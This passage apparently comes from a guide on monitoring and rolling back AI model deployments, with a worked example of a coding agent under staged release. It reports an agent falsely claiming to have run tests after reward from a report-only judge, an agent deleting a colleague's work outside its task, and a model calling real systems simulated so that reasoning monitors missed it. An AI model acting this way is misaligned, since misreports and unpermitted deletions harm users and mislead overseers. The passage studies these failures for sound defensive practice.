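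Users' reactions are one sign to watch. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, reports that reasoning models can identify previously unknown misbehaviour from these reactions. For a coding agent, useful signs include users correcting it, repeating requests and undoing its changes. Reactions are less useful for detecting flattery, which users may enjoy.

Developers need to monitor a model's actions as well as its reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its security incidents, those that read the model's reasoning missed the worst incident because the model repeatedly described real systems as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Developers also need complete records. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, and the company did not identify a fourth, from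 January, until August.

The team should write down the conditions for withdrawing the new model before any user gets access, and keep the old model ready to replace it. The most urgent problems can't wait for a meeting. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools are meant to alert safety staff within 30 minutes and pause activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. A team can also pause training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and held back its largest planned run while it tested behaviour and safeguards on smaller ones.

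### From a failed guardrail to a decision

The team with the dishonest coding agent reads all 140 false reports from its test. In 112 of them, the agent claims to have run tests that it never ran. The reward turns out to include a judge's mark for the final report, and the judge sees the report but not the commands. Results from saved versions show when the problem grew:

| Updates | Pass rate | False claims |
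|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 47% | 3.4% |
| 400 | 50% | 4.9% |
| 600 | 52% | 7.0% |

The version at 200 updates has more than half the gain and might pass as it is. The team wants more, so it resumes training from that version with the judge's score removed from the reward. It could have kept the score and shown the judge the commands, but the guardrail works by comparing reports with commands, so the reward would then have included the guardrail's own check.

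The new version passes 50% of tasks. On 2,000 fresh tasks per model, its rate of false claims is 3.3%, against 3.0% for the old model. The upper bound on the rise is 1.2 points, inside the limit of 2. Its reports are slightly harder to read, but within the limit for that guardrail, and it passes the others. The team gives it 1% of tasks, on these terms:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed deletion outside the task | Return all users to the old model |
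| False claims more than 2 points above the old model's rate in a reviewed random sample | Return all users to the old model |
| Monitoring or record-keeping fails | Pause the agent until it works again |
| Users correct the agent more often, for no known reason | Don't add users; read trajectories |

After 8,000 tasks, a monitor flags an agent for deleting a colleague's unfinished work because it conflicted with the agent's own change, and a reviewer confirms it. One case in 8,000 could mean anywhere from about 3 to 700 such deletions a month at full release. The team returns everyone to the old model that day and refuses the wider release, even though the false claims that prompted the repair are no longer a problem. The agent never needed permission to delete other people's work, so the team removes that permission, replays the case and similar ones, and restarts the release at 1%.
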